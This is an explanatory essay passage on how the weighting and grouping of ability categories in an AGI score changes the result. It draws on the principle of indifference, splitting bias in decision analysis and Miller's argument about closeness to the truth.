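Equal weights can seem like the obvious choice when nobody knows which abilities matter most. Probability theory has a similar old rule, the principle of indifference, which gives each of n possibilities a probability of 1/n if there is no reason to think any of them more likely than another. This works well for the faces of a die, but in other cases the probabilities depend on how we divide up the possibilities.

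Suppose we know only that a kilogram of some substance takes up between 1 and 3 litres. By the principle of indifference, there is a 50% chance that its volume is below 2 litres. We could equally well describe the substance by its density, which must be between 1/3 and 1 kilogram per litre. The middle of that range is 2/3, so there is a 50% chance that the density is above 2/3, and therefore a 50% chance that the volume is below 1.5 litres. If both answers were right, there would be no chance of a volume between 1.5 and 2 litres.

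The same thing happens with a short list of possibilities. Someone draws one card from each of two shuffled packs and turns over the first, which is black. If each card is equally likely to be black or red, the chance that the second is also black is one-half. If we instead treat "both black", "both red" and "one of each" as equally likely, the chance is two-thirds. We know one-half is correct only because we know how the cards were drawn. The principle of indifference doesn't determine which way of listing the possibilities is right.

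An evaluator with no opinion about which abilities matter more is in a similar position. With the ten published categories, the evaluator gives long-term memory 20% of the weight, because two of them concern it. If those two are merged, leaving nine categories, the same evaluator gives it 11.1%. We can't determine which list is right as we can with shuffled cards, because a weight isn't a prediction that anyone can check.

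One common fix is to apply the principle only to possibilities that can't be divided into smaller ones of the same kind. An evaluator would then need to find the smallest units of ability, which may not exist. In the October 2025 score, fluency is one sub-ability of memory retrieval, but the paper divides it into six kinds, including thinking of ideas, naming objects and sketching figures, and each of those could be divided further.

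The principle also assumes that we have no reason to treat the possibilities differently. Hendrycks and colleagues seem to have one, since they call memory storage "perhaps the most significant bottleneck" on the way to AGI. They could just mean that storage is the furthest behind. But they also point out that an AI without it has to relearn the context in every interaction, which suggests that storage matters more than, say, quick reactions.

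They chose equal weights because the score is meant to favour breadth, and they don't claim that the weights are neutral. They describe the result as "one of many possible configurations".

### Can a purpose settle the weights?

People usually want a measurement for some reason, and the reason can tell them which abilities matter. Imagine three organisations that each divide 100 points among the ten categories. A helpline wants an AI to answer phone calls, a government agency is worried about AI that could assist dangerous research, and a company wants an AI colleague for a project lasting several months. They might choose weights like these:

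| Category | GPT-5's mark | Helpline | Research risk | Long project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 90 | 15 | 30 | 0 |
| Reading and writing | 100 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 100 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 70 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Working memory | 40 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Memory storage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Memory retrieval | 40 | 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Visual processing | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
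| Auditory processing | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Speed | 30 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **GPT-5's total** | | **58.5%** | **82%** | **36%** |

These totals differ more than those from any of the plausible regroupings, but they don't conflict, because each organisation is asking about something different.

Knowing what an AI will be used for can also help decide how finely to divide its abilities. It makes sense to score two abilities separately if the user would care which one failed. The company with the long project may need an AI that remembers both the gist of last month's meetings and the exact wording of a contract, so the company should score those two kinds of memory separately. The helpline doesn't need to, because it starts every call afresh.

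An evaluator could weight each ability in general intelligence by removing abilities from a system one at a time and counting the tasks it could no longer do. This might give memory storage a large weight, and other people could check the reason for it.

It is difficult to weight abilities by how much tasks depend on them, because most tasks need several at once. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that understanding a film takes vision, hearing and working memory. Losing any one could spoil the task, so each seems to deserve full credit, and the weights add up to more than 100%. We could instead share the credit equally among the abilities a task needs, but then the weights depend on how we group the abilities. If a task needs reasoning and long-term memory, each gets half the credit. If we split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, and the task needs both, together they get two-thirds.

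Definitions of general intelligence also serve different purposes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rates definitions of AGI by how well they let independent people judge whether a system qualifies. It names three other jobs for a definition: giving people a shared vocabulary, supporting forecasts, or triggering safety measures early. Someone who wants early safety measures should accept some false alarms, whereas a judge deciding whether AGI has arrived should not. According to the article, its criteria would probably need different weights for these other jobs. The criteria apply to definitions, but abilities also need different weights for different purposes.

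The article also describes a case where a lot of money depended on the definition of AGI. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until OpenAI declared AGI and an independent panel verified the claim. In April 2026, the companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. For a contract like the earlier one, agreeing on the list of abilities in advance may matter more than having the best possible list.

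Hendrycks and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining some kinds of AI separately. "Pandemic AI", for example, could engineer and produce a pathogen that could cause a pandemic, and "recursive AI" could do all AI research without human help. Either might arrive before or after AGI. The government agency in the example would therefore do better to test for dangerous research skills directly than to reweight an AGI score.

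They also say the score isn't meant to measure economic value or predict automation, which rules out one purpose that might have been used to set the weights. The main purpose left is to measure breadth. But an evaluator has to decide what counts as a separate area before measuring breadth, so that purpose can't determine how finely to divide abilities.

### Can experts set the weights?

Decision analysts often ask people how much weight to give each objective, for example when a government compares energy plans that differ in cost, pollution and effects on jobs. They arrange the objectives in a tree, with broad ones at the top and more detailed ones below.

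Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, tested whether the amount of detail in such a tree affects the weights people give. Participants weighted trees with three objectives, split into three, four, five or six attributes. They gave significantly more weight to the parts of a tree that had more detail, an effect now known as splitting bias. The bias appeared with several methods of measuring weights, but was somewhat weaker when the researchers inferred the weights from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues thought that spelling out an attribute makes it more noticeable and easier to bring to mind.

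People make a similar mistake with probabilities. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, found in five studies that people's estimates drift towards equal probabilities for whatever list of events they are given. People who knew more about the subject showed less of this bias, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed some. Fox and Clemen suggest that people start by applying the principle of indifference, giving every event on the list the same probability, and then adjust too little. They also argue that the greater noticeability of listed events can't fully explain the effect.

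The wording of a question alone can suggest a list of possible answers. If people are asked whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, they may think of two possibilities, yes and no, and start from a probability of one-half. If they are asked which day will be hottest, they may think of seven possibilities and give Sunday a starting probability of one-seventh. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a replication of a 2003 study by Fox and Rottenstreich, gives this example.

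Jacobi and Hobbs (2007), in *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, built a model of weighting on the same idea. A simplified version shows what could happen with an AGI score. Suppose an expert believes that long-term memory deserves 10% in total, but starts from equal weights and moves only halfway towards that belief:

| List given to the expert | Long-term memory's share with equal weights | Expert's answer |
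|---|---|---|
| Nine categories, one for long-term memory | 11.1% | 10.6% |
| Ten categories, two for long-term memory | 20% | 15% |
| Twelve categories, four for long-term memory | 33.3% | 21.7% |

If we knew the expert always moved halfway, we could work back to the intended 10%. Jacobi and Hobbs designed their model to make this kind of correction, but an analyst first has to estimate how far people adjust.

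Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, reviewed earlier experiments on splitting bias and found that all of them had detected it. The bias appeared even when researchers told participants to avoid it. But most of the research had used students and hypothetical decisions, so Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy cases. In most of these, people weighted the main objectives first and then divided each one's weight among its parts.

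The parts of large branches tended to get too little weight in these cases, which Marttunen and colleagues call asymmetry bias. In 71% of 103 sets of weights, parts of the smallest branch had more weight on average than parts of the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two branches had similar total weights even though one had more parts. The October 2025 score has the same pattern. Speed and memory retrieval each get 10%, so the ten parts of speed are worth 1% each, while the two parts of retrieval are worth 6% and 4%.

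Marttunen and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern isn't necessarily a mistake, because people may have wanted those weights. Participants also distinguished between the main objectives, giving the least important 15% of the weight on average and the most important 43%. Experts' answers therefore contain information about what they value, but the effect of splitting a category depends on how they are asked.

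Averaging a panel's weights may not help. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998), in *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, warn that the average weights of a large group tend towards equality and don't describe the individuals in it. If one expert gives reasoning 80% and memory 20%, and another does the reverse, their average is 50% each, which neither believes. If a panel disagreed strongly about ten categories, its average weights could end up close to 10% each, or close to 11.1% each if the list had nine.

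It might be better to ask experts to compare whole systems. For example, they could judge whether an AI with perfect scores except for a zero in memory storage is closer to AGI than one that scores 80% in everything. An evaluator could calculate weights from many such comparisons. The results of Weber and colleagues suggest that these weights would be less sensitive to how abilities are split. Giving two groups of experts different lists of abilities would also show how much the list affected their answers.

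### Miller's argument about closeness to the truth

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with the idea that one false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Many want to keep it because it would allow for scientific progress even if all theories so far have been false. One proposal is to compare theories by counting the basic facts each gets wrong. In 1974 the philosopher David Miller objected that the count depends on which facts we treat as basic.

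The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the objection with an example about the weather. Suppose that it is in fact hot, rainy and windy. A theory that predicts cold, rainy and windy weather makes one mistake, and a theory that predicts cold, dry and still weather makes three. Now introduce two new words. Weather is "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or neither. We can describe the same theories with these words:

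| | Description in ordinary words | Mistakes | Description in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | hot, rainy, windy | 0 | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 0 |
| Theory A | cold, rainy, windy | 1 | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Theory B | cold, dry, windy | 2 | cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Theory C | cold, dry, still | 3 | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Theory A is closest to the truth when we use the ordinary words and furthest from it when we use the new ones. We can't reject the new words just because their definitions are complicated. Someone who grew up with them could define "rainy" as "hot and Minnesotan, or neither" and would find our word just as complicated.

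This is partly like the problem with AGI scores. The same theory makes no mistakes in both vocabularies, but the distance of the other theories from it depends on the vocabulary. Similarly, the same systems score 100% under every grouping, but GPT-5 can be 43 points short of 100% under one grouping and 39 under another.

But Miller's change of vocabulary is far more drastic than regrouping. Theories A and C are both wrong about the temperature, but A is right about the rain and the wind, while C is wrong about them too. C still scores better in the new vocabulary. If one system does at least as well as another on every test, merging or splitting categories can never rank it lower.

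To get Miller's result with an AGI score, we would have to replace some of the tests. Suppose AGI requires reasoning, memory and vision, and we keep the reasoning test but replace the other two. A system passes the first new test if it has both reasoning and memory or neither, and the second if it has both reasoning and vision or neither. A system that can't do anything would pass two of the three tests, and a system that lacks only reasoning would fail all three.

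Nobody would accept that as a measure of intelligence, because evenness isn't an ability and gaining an ability shouldn't lower a system's score. So we can reject Miller-style vocabularies for AGI without settling deep questions about language. But this doesn't help us choose between nine categories and ten, because both lists consist of genuine abilities.

Some philosophers answer Miller by saying that some vocabularies are more natural than others. On this view, words like "hot" and "rainy" match real divisions in the world, while "Minnesotan" does not. The philosopher David Armstrong thought we would learn from developed science which properties are genuine. For human abilities, the relevant science is psychology. Its findings support grouping induction with deduction rather than with rhythm, but psychologists haven't agreed on how many categories there are, and the equivalent science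 for AI is much younger.

The encyclopedia raises the objection that if we don't know which vocabulary is the natural one, we can't estimate how close a theory is to the truth. One answer is to give each candidate vocabulary a probability and take a weighted average. Someone might put 50% on the published ten categories, 30% on the list that merges storage with retrieval, and 20% on the list that merges knowledge, literacy and mathematics. GPT-5's expected score would then be

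0.5 × 57.0 + 0.3 × 61.1 + 0.2 × 47.1 = 56.3%

Assigning probabilities to different lists of abilities is a reasonable way to express uncertainty about which list is right. But someone still has to decide which lists to include, and giving every list the same probability would apply the principle of indifference again.

Another reply to Miller is that the two vocabularies don't make the same claims. Theory A is one step from the truth in one vocabulary and three steps away in the other, so perhaps the two descriptions of it aren't equivalent. If the same is true of AGI scores, 57% and 61% measure different things and so can't conflict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly describes rival definitions of AGI as different quantities rather than different estimates of one quantity.

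That seems right for definitions that use different tests. It is less convincing for two groupings of the same results, because it implies that people who agreed on every mark could never disagree about how far GPT-5 is from AGI. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem for theories of truth. If choosing a vocabulary is only a matter of taste, two groups of researchers could gather the same evidence and reach corresponding conclusions, yet one would be close to the truth and the other far from it. To avoid this, a realist has to say that some vocabularies really are better.

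### Disclosing the choice

If several lists are reasonable, evaluators should at least say clearly which one they used and why. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to report the full profile because the total "could be misleading". They also suggest that future work could explore other tasks and weights.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (June 2026) proposes that choices such as the weights "require disclosure". It gives this kind of definition only a middle rating for stability because those choices remain open. It also warns that a number can make it hard to see the judgments behind it, so people may trust a number based on judgments they would have questioned.

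The article's test of stability would also be useful for regrouping abilities. The test is whether the people in charge fix the threshold before seeing any results, record changes, keep older results interpretable, and apply revisions only to later results. For an AGI score, this would mean publishing the categories and weights before testing a new model. If psychologists split another broad ability and evaluators adopted the change, the evaluators would also need to recalculate GPT-4's and GPT-5's totals using the new list. Otherwise, readers couldn't tell progress in AI from a change in the categories.

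These rules would make it harder for a company to choose a flattering grouping after seeing its own model's results. They wouldn't show that the published weights are right, and the article's author says nobody else has yet tested the framework. Disclosure is most useful when it includes the detailed marks, as in the October 2025 paper, because readers can then try other lists.
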